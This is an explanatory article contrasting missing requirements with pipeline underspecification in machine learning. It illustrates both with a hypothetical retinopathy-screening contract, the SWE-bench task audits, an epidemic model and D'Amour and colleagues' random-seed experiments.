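# Two meanings of underspecification in machine learning and why they get conflated

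## What are specifications, acceptance tests and held-out tests?

Machine-learning writers use "underspecification" for two different problems. The first is missing requirements, where nobody has stated what a system must do, or stated it precisely enough to judge an output by it. The second is pipeline underspecification, where one training procedure can return many models that score about equally on a test with familiar data but behave differently once conditions change.

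Both problems matter most when somebody has to decide whether a system is fit for use. To help make that decision, software engineers test a product against a written statement of what it must do, and machine-learning engineers score a model on data they kept back from training.

### Requirements and specifications

A requirement states what a system must or must not do in the conditions where people will use it. "Specification" means much the same in everyday speech, but some engineers distinguish the two. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995), a requirement is entirely about the environment, the part of the world where people feel a system's effects. A specification describes how the machine behaves at its interface with that environment.

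Their example is the software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments. A programmer cannot implement that requirement as it stands, because the computer gets no signal when a visitor enters. It gets a signal when somebody inserts a coin and another when somebody pushes the barrier, and it can send signals that lock and unlock the barrier.

At a turnstile, visitors cannot enter without first pushing the barrier, the next visitor cannot push until the previous one has gone through, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Given these facts, the programmer can aim to have the computer keep the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins. This rule is a specification because it mentions only events that the computer can detect or cause.

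The facts about the turnstile are domain assumptions. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that condenses the definitions in Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", separates them from requirements by grammatical mood. A domain assumption is in the indicative and describes how the environment is without the machine or in spite of it. A requirement expresses the customer's wish for how the environment should be because of the machine. Zave later summed up the paper's view of requirements by saying that the environment is not just the most important thing but "the only thing".

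A short formula ties the three kinds of statement together:

D, S ⊢ R

D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirements. The sign ⊢ stands for entailment, so anyone who accepts D and S must also accept R. Neither D nor S alone entails R. If visitors start climbing over the barrier, people get into the zoo without paying even though the turnstile software still meets its specification. The failure comes from a false statement in D, not from a mistake in the code.

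Regulators use the words more loosely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, treats a specification as a document that states requirements. In the FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation*, a requirement can be any customer need or expectation, stated or implied. Verification compares the output of each stage of development with the requirements for that stage. Validation also checks whether the specifications match what users need, because a product can meet its specifications without meeting those needs.

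### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test is a test that a buyer, operator or regulator uses to decide whether to accept a system for use. The definition engineers commonly cite comes from the IEEE, an engineering professional body, and the FDA's *Glossary of Computer System Software Development Terminology* reprints it. It defines acceptance testing as testing to determine whether a system satisfies its acceptance criteria, so that the customer can accept or refuse it. The same glossary calls a requirement testable to the degree that its wording lets people set criteria and run tests to see whether the system meets them. "The model should detect at least 90% of diseased eyes in photographs from this camera" meets that standard, but "The model should be reliable" does not.

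According to the IEEE's *Acceptance Testing*, the customer needs to know whether the system does its job under the conditions it will face in service. This is harder to find out than whether it works on a test bench, and some buyers test the two separately. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that the US Air Force uses developmental tests to check a system against technical specifications and the contract. In its operational tests, representative personnel use the system in conditions as close as possible to those expected in combat.

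Testers usually expect conventional software to pass every test case, but learned systems rarely pass them all. *System acceptance testing*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source software foundation for the finance industry, accepts a pass rate below 100% for applications built on large language models and treats quality as a matter of degree. The buyer then has to specify how many failures, and which kinds, are tolerable.

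In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Berry examines that question using software that picks out images containing stop signs. Nobody can write a rule that identifies all and only such images, so Berry builds the specification from measures of success, acceptable values for those measures, and facts about the setting. Suppose that 200 images in a set of 1,000 contain a stop sign, and the software returns 400 images, 190 of which contain one. It has found 95% of the images with stop signs, but fewer than half of the images it returned are correct.

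Those figures may be good enough if the images will be used to train another system, since people have time to check 400 pictures and remove the mistakes. The same figures would be dangerous in a self-driving car, because the car would repeatedly brake for signs that aren't there, and the drivers behind wouldn't expect it. The software and its scores are the same in both cases, so a score alone isn't enough to decide whether a system is acceptable.

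Berry also applies D, S ⊢ R to systems that learn from data. For them, D has to include the assumption that the learning data are true and representative of the real world. No proof can establish this assumption, so someone has to check it by observation, and the result can differ between the places where the system is used.

### How a model gets its score

The most common kind of machine learning starts from examples with known answers, such as photographs of eyes that specialists have labelled "diseased" or "healthy". Engineers choose a family of mathematical functions that turn a photograph into an answer. (Statisticians call this choice the model's specification, but Jackson and Zave use the word differently.) A program called an optimiser then searches this family for a function that makes few errors on the examples, adjusting the function's internal numbers step by step. These numbers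 usually start at random values, which the computer generates from a number called the random seed.

The function that comes out is a predictor. The training pipeline is the whole procedure that produced and checked it, including the family of functions, the optimiser, the random seed and the validation at the end. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, the study that gave pipeline underspecification its name, describe the aim of training as a low value of

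risk(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here f is the predictor, X is an input such as a photograph, and Y is the correct answer. The loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is. E is the average over the training distribution P, which the examples come from. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the predictor's error rate on photographs from P.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, because it covers every photograph the source could ever yield. Engineers also can't estimate it fairly from the training examples, because the predictor may have memorised them. So they use a held-out test, which means setting aside some of the labelled examples at random before training and counting the predictor's errors on them afterwards.

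The estimate is sound if the examples are "independent and identically distributed" (iid). Identically distributed means that every example comes from the same source, with the same mix of patients, cameras and diseases. Independent means that one example carries no information about the others. Independence is easy to lose by accident. Two photographs of the same patient's eyes resemble each other, and if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the score will overstate how well the predictor works on new patients. Careful researchers therefore split their data by patient, so that all of a patient's photographs are in the same set.

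When those conditions are met, a held-out score supports a claim about the predictor's aggregate performance on future data from P. D'Amour and colleagues call this claim a contract. Suppose a predictor gets 950 of 1,000 held-out photographs right. By the usual formula for sampling error, its accuracy on further photographs from the same source is probably between about 93.6% and 96.4%.

The claim is about an average, though. If 40 of the 1,000 photographs came from one old camera and the predictor got 20 of those wrong, its accuracy could still be 95% overall, but it would be no better than a coin toss for anyone using only the old camera. The claim is also about one source, so it does not extend to a camera, a hospital or a group of patients that P leaves out.

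A deployment shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies committee that studied the Air Force's testing was certain that deployed models will be used in conditions absent from their training data, and that they will then behave in unanticipated ways.

### A clinic buys a screening model

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It affects more than 100 million people and is a leading cause of preventable blindness. Screening involves photographing the back of the eye and looking for signs of damage, and companies now sell software that checks the photographs. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of one such product in more than 1,200 patients.

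Suppose that a clinic wants to buy a model of this kind. The vendor trained it on photographs from several types of camera, and its held-out score is excellent. The model also has to work on the clinic's camera, which is of a different type. In the terms of the formula, R is the requirement that the clinic refer its patients with retinopathy to a specialist, whichever camera took the picture. S describes which answers the model gives to which photographs, and how often they are right. D includes the assumption that the clinic's photographs resemble the vendor's. The new camera may make that assumption false. The model might still work in that case, but the clinic cannot infer from the vendor's score that R will be met.

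A change of camera can affect the detection of some eye conditions much more than others. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, trained models on photographs from a Canon camera and tested them on held-out Canon photographs and on photographs from a Nikon, using a Brazilian dataset of 8,524 patients. Most of the scores are AUROCs, which give the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. For diabetic retinopathy, the score was almost the same on the Canon (0.940) and the Nikon (0.946). For signs of retinopathy caused by high blood pressure, it fell from 0.864 to 0.690. For haemorrhages (small bleeds in the retina), it fell from 0.804 to 0.569, although the uncertainty ranges around those two figures are wide and overlap slightly.

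The results for staging, or grading how far diabetic retinopathy has advanced, are the most awkward for a buyer, because anyone choosing by the Canon scores would have picked a method that did worse than another on the Nikon. Tang measured agreement with the specialists' grades, where 1 is perfect agreement. The method with the best Canon score fell from 0.692 to 0.527 on the Nikon, while another rose from 0.662 to 0.716.

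Tang acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effect of the camera itself from the effect of poorer pictures. Specialists judged 18.6% of the Nikon images inadequate, against 8.8% of the Canon images, mostly because the picture did not show enough of the retina. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to know the cause, but less so for a clinic whose camera takes the poorer pictures, because its patients get the same results whatever the cause.

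Other systems have performed better. *Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes one that scored between 0.89 and 0.99 at detecting disease beyond the mild stage in images from four types of camera. *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers*, a review, cites another that scored 0.936 on its main dataset and between 0.889 and 0.983 on ten outside datasets, so some of the outside datasets were easier for it than the main one.

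The clinic cannot tell in advance which of these cases its purchase will resemble. It has the vendor's held-out score, a contract it can still amend, and perhaps a few hundred photographs from its own camera that a specialist could label before the clinic signs.

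## What is missing when requirements are missing?

The clinic can still amend its contract, so it should check what the contract requires. Requirements can be missing in four ways, and each needs a different fix.

### Four gaps in a contract

Some photographs don't show enough of the retina for anyone to read. Suppose nobody at the clinic or the vendor has thought about them. The model can only answer "diseased" or "healthy", so it gives every unreadable photograph one of those answers, and some patients go home reassured by a photograph that nobody could read. The staff would object as soon as they noticed, although no document forbids it. The clinic never asked for the third answer it needed, "take the photograph again".

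To find a requirement that nobody has thought of, developers have to search for it. Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, built a checklist of 59 concerns to guide that search. It covers the system's objectives, its users' experience, the infrastructure, the model and the data. They tried it with students, with practitioners and in two projects at a large Brazilian e-commerce company, and concluded that it helps teams uncover requirements they have overlooked. It can't help teams find concerns that the checklist itself omits.

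A requirement can also be known but unwritten. Everybody at the clinic knows that its camera differs from the vendor's, but the contract requires only that the model find 90% of diseased eyes, because the person who drafted it assumed the model would work with the clinic's camera. In the vendor's tests, the model finds 94% of diseased eyes in pictures from the vendor's own cameras, so the vendor delivers it. Under the FDA's broad definition, which counts implied needs, the clinic had a camera requirement, but the vendor can fairly reply that it met the contract. This gap is easy to close, because somebody at the clinic already knows the answer and the vendor only has to ask.

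Requirements can also be missing for which groups of people a model must treat alike. Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*. One said that tools for balancing out discrimination exist, but that developers have to know beforehand which attributes to balance.

Suppose the contract contains the sentence "The model must work for all patients". If this means that the model never makes a mistake, no product will pass. If it means that the model works equally well for old and young patients, a tester still has to know which groups to compare and how large a difference matters. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Datamorphic Testing*, list similar statements from other fields, such as a requirement that software identify the people in a picture using a database of faces. They argue that engineers cannot refine such statements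 far enough to design test cases or check the results.

A sentence of this kind leaves open three decisions that *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes: what to assess, how to measure it, and what result is good enough. The clinic could assess whether the model misses more disease in some age groups than in others. It could measure the share of diseased eyes that the model finds in each group, and require at least 90% in all of them. It would also need enough patients in each group. If the test includes only 20 diseased eyes from people over 80 and the model finds 18, its true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

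A testable requirement can still be the wrong one. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees complained that customers don't understand the performance measures, and another gave the example of a dataset in which 10% of the entries are errors. A program that never reports an error would be 90% accurate on it. A clinic where one patient in ten has retinopathy could therefore demand 90% accuracy and get a model that classifies every patient as healthy.

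Finally, two clear requirements can conflict. Suppose that 100 of the clinic's next 1,000 patients have retinopathy. The contract requires the model to find at least 95 of them, because missed disease can blind people. It also limits referrals to 150, because the specialist has no more appointments. The model gives each photograph a score, and the clinic refers patients whose score is above a cut-off. With a low cut-off, the model finds 95 of the 100, but the clinic refers 295 people, 200 of them healthy. With a high cut-off, the clinic refers only 120 people, but the model finds only 80 of the 100.

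If no cut-off in between satisfies both clauses, the contract doesn't settle whether to refer a borderline patient. A better model might satisfy both, so the conflict depends on what vendors can build as well as on the wording. Until such a model exists, somebody has to decide which clause takes priority. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees, who worked in finance, had customers who made this kind of decision, usually accepting weaker predictions in exchange for results that people could explain.

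### Why machine learning invites the problem

Conventional software projects have all four gaps too. Machine learning makes them more likely because developers often choose it when they cannot write down the function they want.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, illustrate this with pedestrians. Anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this description leaves out a person in a wheelchair. Anything 8 feet tall or more is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but many shorter things aren't pedestrians either. No list of conditions picks out all pedestrians and nothing else. If developers had such a list, they could program it, and Salay and Czarnecki propose requiring them to do so in safety-critical work. Engineers can program a car with suitable sensors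 to detect any obstacle within 10 metres, but they need examples to make it detect pedestrians.

Similarly, in eye screening, a specialist can point to a haemorrhage in a photograph but can't define one as a pattern of pixels. The vendor therefore collects photographs labelled by specialists and uses the labels in place of a definition. Villamizar and colleagues cite the software engineer Christian Kästner's remark that a trained model can be seen as a specification derived from data. On this view, the model's behaviour can be wrong even if the learning algorithm contains no mistakes.

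Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. A specification covers every input of a given kind, possibly infinitely many, while a training set covers only its own examples, and nobody can guarantee that these are representative. Dangerous situations are often rare, so even a representative set may contain very few of them. Training also does not count as verification, because it fits the model to those same examples.

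Developers also can't promise a level of accuracy before they have tried to reach it. In a conventional project, the customer and the developer agree on requirements at the start and check the product against them at the end. When nobody knows what accuracy is achievable, the customer has a reason to wait for the developer to report a score before setting a threshold. Vogelsang and Borg cite a survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka in which practitioners named requirements engineering as the hardest part of building machine learning systems.

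### Two ways to make a specification out of data

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) proposes specifying the data when they stand in for a specification of the system. Held-out test data come from the same source as the training data, and often nobody has established that this source resembles the data the system will encounter in use.

Kuwajima and colleagues propose starting with the test data. The developer and the customer agree on test data that reflect the conditions of use, and these data serve as the requirements specification. The developer then assembles whatever training data will produce a model that does well on the test, and the training data serve as the design specification.

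Their example is a self-driving car that has to tell pedestrians from vehicles. The test data consist of 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, and each condition has its own targets. On fine days, when many pedestrians are about, the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles. On fine nights it must recognise 85% of each. A version for the clinic, with invented figures, could look like this:

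| Photographs in the test set | Share of the test set | Diseased eyes the model must find | Healthy eyes it must clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's camera, good picture | 70% | 95% | 85% |
| Clinic's camera, poor picture | 20% | 90% | 60% |
| Older camera at a second site | 10% | 90% | 80% |

A table like this would close some of the gaps in the contract. It puts the camera requirement in writing. Rows for age groups would make "works for all patients" testable. The two targets in each row record how much disease the clinic will risk missing to spare healthy people a referral, although a vendor may be unable to meet both.

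The table leaves out any requirement that nobody has thought of. Trying to list everything is also difficult. Kuwajima and colleagues mention a catalogue of 1,469 hazards for computer vision, and the conditions soon combine into more cases than anyone can test. They also accept that test data cannot show certain properties, such as whether the model's answer stays the same when the picture changes very slightly, and they would check those separately. Salay and Czarnecki's objection to training sets applies to test sets too, because even a carefully chosen test set gives the right answers only for its own photographs.

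To see how much this matters for existing quality standards, Kuwajima and colleagues examined SQuaRE, an international standard for measuring software quality. They asked whether each of 366 quantities used in the standard would become unmeasurable because machine-learning models lack a requirements specification, a design specification, robustness or transparency. Of the 1,464 combinations of quantity and missing property, they judged 20 to be affected, eight of them by the lack of a requirements specification. This is a small share, but the eight include the number of incorrect functions, which an acceptance tester can hardly do without.

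The table doesn't show where the percentages should come from. Berry, who builds a specification from measures, acceptable values and facts about the setting, proposes to base them on human performance. Several experts label the same images, and their average success becomes the standard that the software has to reach. He measures success by recall, the share of the right items that are found, and precision, the share of the items found that are right. In terms of D, S ⊢ R, the requirement for the stop-sign software is to return only images that contain stop signs, as well as a human would, and the measures and thresholds belong to S.

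Berry's approach deals well with conflicts between measures because he wants the specification to state their relative importance. But his human standard has a weakness. If the specialists tend to overlook a certain kind of small bleed, the reference labels will omit it too, and a model won't be penalized for missing it. Berry also leaves for future work the question of how representative the data must be, which Kuwajima and colleagues address more fully. A buyer could use both proposals, taking the rows of the table from a study of the clinic's conditions and the percentages from a study of its specialists.

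Even then, Berry leaves some decisions to engineering judgement, such as what a buyer should do if one measure just misses its threshold while all the others beat theirs. An acceptance test has to end in a decision, so the contract would also have to name who makes it.

### What testers lose without a specification

Salay and Czarnecki estimated the cost of having no specification by working through ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics and software in cars. Its part on software lists 83 methods for preventing, finding or tolerating faults. For each method, the standard gives a degree of recommendation at four levels of risk, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Salay and Czarnecki asked which of the methods for verification and testing would still be usable if developers had no specification. For each level of risk a, they computed

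score(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over all the methods m of one type. C(m) is 1 if the method is still usable and 0 if it isn't. R(m, a) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that level and 2 if it highly recommends it. Suppose a level has two highly recommended methods and one recommended method. If only one method, a highly recommended one, is still usable, the score is 2/5, or 0.4.

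Averaged over the four levels, the score without a specification was 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. About half of what the standard recommends, weighted by the strength of each recommendation, is therefore unavailable. When developers had a specification but could not interpret the model's inner workings, the score was 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing. Testing therefore depends much more on knowing what the model should do than on understanding how it works.

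These figures depend on the two researchers' judgement of which methods are still usable, and they count recommendations rather than the faults each method would catch. They probably understate the loss for a neural network that reads retinal photographs, because such a network is hard both to interpret and to specify, and the analysis scores those obstacles separately. One method still usable without a specification is a walkthrough, in which a person inspects the model's logic for mistakes. Salay and Czarnecki think this is feasible for a model that detects pedestrians because everybody is an expert on pedestrians, but few people have that expertise in retinas.

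As a remedy, they propose partial specifications, which are rules that every correct answer must obey even though they don't determine the answer. "Under 8 feet tall" is such a rule for pedestrians. Another kind is an invariant, a change to the input that must leave the output alone:

F(g(I)) = F(I)

Here F is the model, I is a picture and g is the change, such as moving the pedestrian to another part of the picture or adding snow. The clinic could treat the change of camera in the same way, by photographing the same patients with both types of camera and counting how often the model's answer changes. Nobody would have to define retinopathy in pixels. But a model that labels every eye healthy would pass this test, so the clinic would also need one that compares the model's answers with a specialist's.

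Partial specifications can also rely on terms that are themselves hard to define. A rule that pedestrians have legs and a torso helps only if the software can recognise legs and torsos, which are no easier to define than pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest describing the body as a jointed wire frame, which a program can try to fit to an image.

### Stating a task and checking its result

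A partial specification lets a tester check some answers without a full statement of the task. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to verify that a result accomplishes it. In conventional software, a requirements document can state the task, and tests with expected outputs can check the result.

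Sometimes one sentence is enough to state a task and to let anybody check an answer. "Solve x³ − x = 0" states the task, and anybody can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. This check is incomplete if the task is to find every solution, because it confirms that 0 is a solution but doesn't show that 1 and −1 are missing. "Will AGI happen by 2027?" is not enough for either purpose, because AGI (artificial general intelligence) is not well defined and there is no clear way to grade an answer.

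A check can also demand more than the task states. This happened in SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks for comparing AI models. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue text and the code as it was before the fix. It must change the code to pass tests taken from the original fix, without seeing those tests.

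OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers checked 1,699 of these tasks, with three labelling each one. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one task, a user had reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect. To pass, a model had to add a warning that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words the project's developers had agreed on. The user's report didn't include those words or ask for a warning.

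OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks it had checked and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. It used the most severe of the three labels for each task, so one developer's doubts were enough to remove it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had probably removed too many. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set contains more easy tasks, but success rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

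The filter still let many faulty tasks through. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the task didn't mention. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair failed if it gave the function any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one task described a single issue, but its tests came from a repair that had addressed three.

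OpenAI picked the tasks that were hard for its model, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. But 59.4% of the 138 tasks is 82, which would be 16% of the set even if all the others were sound.

In the terms of the clinic's contract, these requirements were known but unwritten, because the projects' developers knew them but nobody put them in the task. A model could still meet them if its training data included the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. The scores therefore depended partly on which models had been trained on the answers.

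OpenAI then recommended another set of tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, whose makers had added a requirements section to each task to supply the missing details. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that these sections often include details that no test checks. OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Software agents working with a researcher found faults in 200 of the public tasks, and a panel of engineers found faults in 249. Some tests were too strict, some checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass, and some tasks omitted requirements that the tests enforced.

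Between the two audits, the company also changed its name for this problem from "wide tests" to "underspecified prompts". Both names make sense. When a test checks for behaviour that the task doesn't mention, the test is too wide if nobody needed that behaviour, and the task is incomplete if somebody did. The benchmark alone doesn't show which is at fault, so someone has to ask the people who wanted the software changed.

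### How practitioners specify these systems

Many teams write down very few requirements. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), an international survey of practitioners, found that 37% documented requirements in notebooks, the most common place. Almost 17% said their projects did not document requirements at all. When asked how they gathered requirements, a small share answered "wishful thinking", while most mentioned interviews.

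Later studies of products built on large language models describe similar habits. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) were in use or on trial. Fifteen of the teams had no set of test tasks with expected outputs, and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring, and comparing versions with live users. In a separate survey, 74% of the 31 respondents who described their methods had people check the outputs.

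The teams had practical reasons for this. Regulated fields had little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team customised its product so heavily for each client that no common test would have fitted. A team working on insurance approvals learned of mistakes only when they caused financial losses or delays for patients.

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners and found that many judge outputs by "vibe checks", reading some and forming an impression. The researchers see this as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems and would rather support it than replace it. That is reasonable when nobody has thought of a requirement yet, since people often discover what they want by seeing something they don't want. But an impression is of little use when a clinic and a vendor disagree about whether the product is acceptable.

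According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), developers of systems based on language models increasingly write their requirements as reference datasets, scoring rules and thresholds, and run these checks throughout the system's life. This is close to what Kuwajima and colleagues proposed, with the kind of thresholds Berry wanted. But a dataset, like their table, contains only the situations that somebody thought to include.

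Researchers have paid less attention to how people arrive at requirements. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) found that most studies use language models to help write requirements for other software, and that fewer examine requirements for the models themselves. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a project that developed requirements for a company's personnel chatbot. The researchers interviewed six employees, turned their concerns into explicit requirements and tested a prototype against them. The same survey covers Yuma, a tool that refines a user's specification of the system they want. Such a tool could help capture what the user knows but hasn't written down, though it is less likely to settle a conflict between the clinic's manager, who pays for the referrals, and a patient whom nobody consulted.

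## What does it mean for a training pipeline to be underspecified?

Even if the clinic wrote a complete contract, the vendor's training pipeline could produce several models that do equally well on the vendor's held-out photographs but differently on the clinic's. The vendor would deliver one of them, and no one could tell from the held-out score which one it was.

### From linear equations to predictors

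D'Amour and colleagues introduce the problem with an analogy to linear equations. A system with more unknowns than independent equations has many solutions, and nothing in the equations favours one over another. For example, a + b = 1 holds for (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and infinitely many other pairs.

Suppose that a vendor wants a program to count the small bleeds in a retina. For each photograph, the program measures u, the number of blood-coloured spots, and v, the number of dark spots of any kind. It reports au + bv, where a and b are its parameters. The vendor's lenses are clean, so every dark spot is a bleed and u always equals v. Any pair with a + b = 1 therefore gives the right count for every photograph, both in training and on a held-out test. Taking more photographs with the same cameras would not narrow the choice of a and b.

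The clinic's lens has three specks of dust, so in its photograph of a healthy eye, u is 0 and v is 3. The predictor (1, 0) predicts 0 bleeds, (0, 1) predicts 3, and (0.5, 0.5) predicts 1.5, although all three had perfect scores at the vendor's.

D'Amour and colleagues write F for the function class that the optimiser searches, which here contains every function of the form au + bv. The pipeline looks for a member of F with low risk on the training distribution P. The near-equivalent set F* contains the predictors that the pipeline could return and whose risk is about equally low. If r is the lowest risk within the pipeline's reach and ε is a difference too small to matter, then

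F* = {f in F that the pipeline could return, with risk(f) ≤ r + ε}

The size of ε is a matter of judgement. In the example, F* contains every pair with a + b = 1 that the optimiser might reach.

A large F* can be harmless. For example, two neural networks can have different weights and still give the same answer for every photograph. A large F* is a problem when its members behave differently on inputs unlike those from P. The pipeline may then return a bad predictor even though F* contains a good one, because the held-out test does not distinguish between them.

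The definition changed slightly between the 2020 preprint and the 2022 journal version. In the preprint, D'Amour and colleagues required only that the many predictors have equally strong held-out scores. In the journal version, they also require the predictors to be "distinct", so networks that differ only in their internal numbers don't count separately. They also state that validation is part of the pipeline, so a vendor who starts rejecting models that fail on dusty photographs has a new pipeline with a smaller F*.

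The two abstracts also differ on where the problem is common. The 2020 abstract gives deep learning as its example, while the 2022 abstract points to pipelines that validate mainly on held-out data from the training distribution. The later wording fits the dust example better, since a program with two internal numbers isn't deep learning.

### The epidemic example

D'Amour and colleagues also show the problem in a model of an epidemic. The model divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered. The numbers change over time according to three equations:

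dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. A forecaster wants to learn β and D from daily infection counts and use them to predict the rest of the epidemic.

At first almost everybody is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Its solution is exponential growth:

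I(t) ≈ I(0) × e^((β − 1/D)t)

The early counts therefore reveal β − 1/D but neither β nor D. This is one equation with two unknowns.

Suppose one candidate predictor has β = 1.25 and D = 1, so people are very infectious for a single day. Another has β = 0.35 and D = 10, so people are less infectious but for much longer. Both give a growth rate of 0.25 per day, so infections double about every 2.8 days and 10 cases become roughly 330 in two weeks. If the forecaster sets aside some of the early days as a test set, both predictors will match those days equally well.

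They separate once the supply of susceptible people starts to run down. The product βD is the number of people whom one case infects while everybody else is susceptible, and it is 1.25 for the first pair of values but 3.5 for the other. Infections peak when S has fallen to N/βD, because each case then causes exactly one more. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share of the population infected at the peak:

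1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD

The predicted share of people ill at once is about 2% when βD is 1.25 and about 36% when it is 3.5. In a city of a million people, that is 21,000 or 356,000 people, depending on the predictor.

The pair the optimiser returns can depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the starting value of D. More counts from the same two weeks would hardly help, but a doctor's estimate of how long patients stay infectious would, because D and the growth rate together determine β.

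### Retraining with a different seed

Nobody can list every member of F* for a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it. They trained a model several times, changing only something that should not matter, usually the random seed. After confirming that the resulting predictors had nearly the same held-out scores, they ran stress tests. Some compared groups of people within the test data, some used data from a different source, and some altered an input to see whether the answer changed.

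Changing the seed reaches only a small part of F*, because other optimiser settings could produce more predictors with the same score. So a wide spread between seeds is evidence of underspecification, but a narrow spread doesn't rule it out.

For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network by 2020, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images, and fine-tuned (trained further) 30 copies on ImageNet. They tested both groups on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted versions of the ImageNet test pictures, and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives each group's average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies, both in percentage points.

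| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. On ObjectNet they varied only about twice as much, so the effect of the seed depends heavily on the shift. BiT's extra training data raised its average scores considerably but didn't remove the variation. A copy that did well on one kind of corruption could also do badly on another, so a single stress test was not enough to pick a generally robust copy.

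The experiment closest to the clinic's problem used 10 models that detect diabetic retinopathy and a related swelling of the retina. The models differed only in the seed, and a vendor could have shipped any of them. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports that performance on a type of camera missing from the training data varied more between seeds than one would expect from the standard validation.

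The evidence from dermatology was weaker. D'Amour and colleagues retrained a model that recognises skin conditions in photographs, using different random seeds, and compared its accuracy between skin types. Overall accuracy was stable across seeds, while accuracy within some skin types varied more. Chance would produce some of this difference, because accuracy measured on a tenth of the patients is about three times as variable as accuracy measured on all of them. Some of the skin type labels may also be wrong, as D'Amour and Heller acknowledge, since laypeople trained by dermatologists had estimated them from photographs.

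Another experiment tested whether language models relied on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times for each task, which gave 100 predictors per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. In the stress test, one sentence mentioned a man or a woman and the other referred to a person by occupation, such as a nurse. The researchers measured how closely the ratings followed the actual share of women in each occupation.

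Some of the 100 predictors relied on this association much more than others, and their reliance was only weakly related to their accuracy on the task. The rank correlation between accuracy and reliance on gender was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for working out whom a pronoun refers to.

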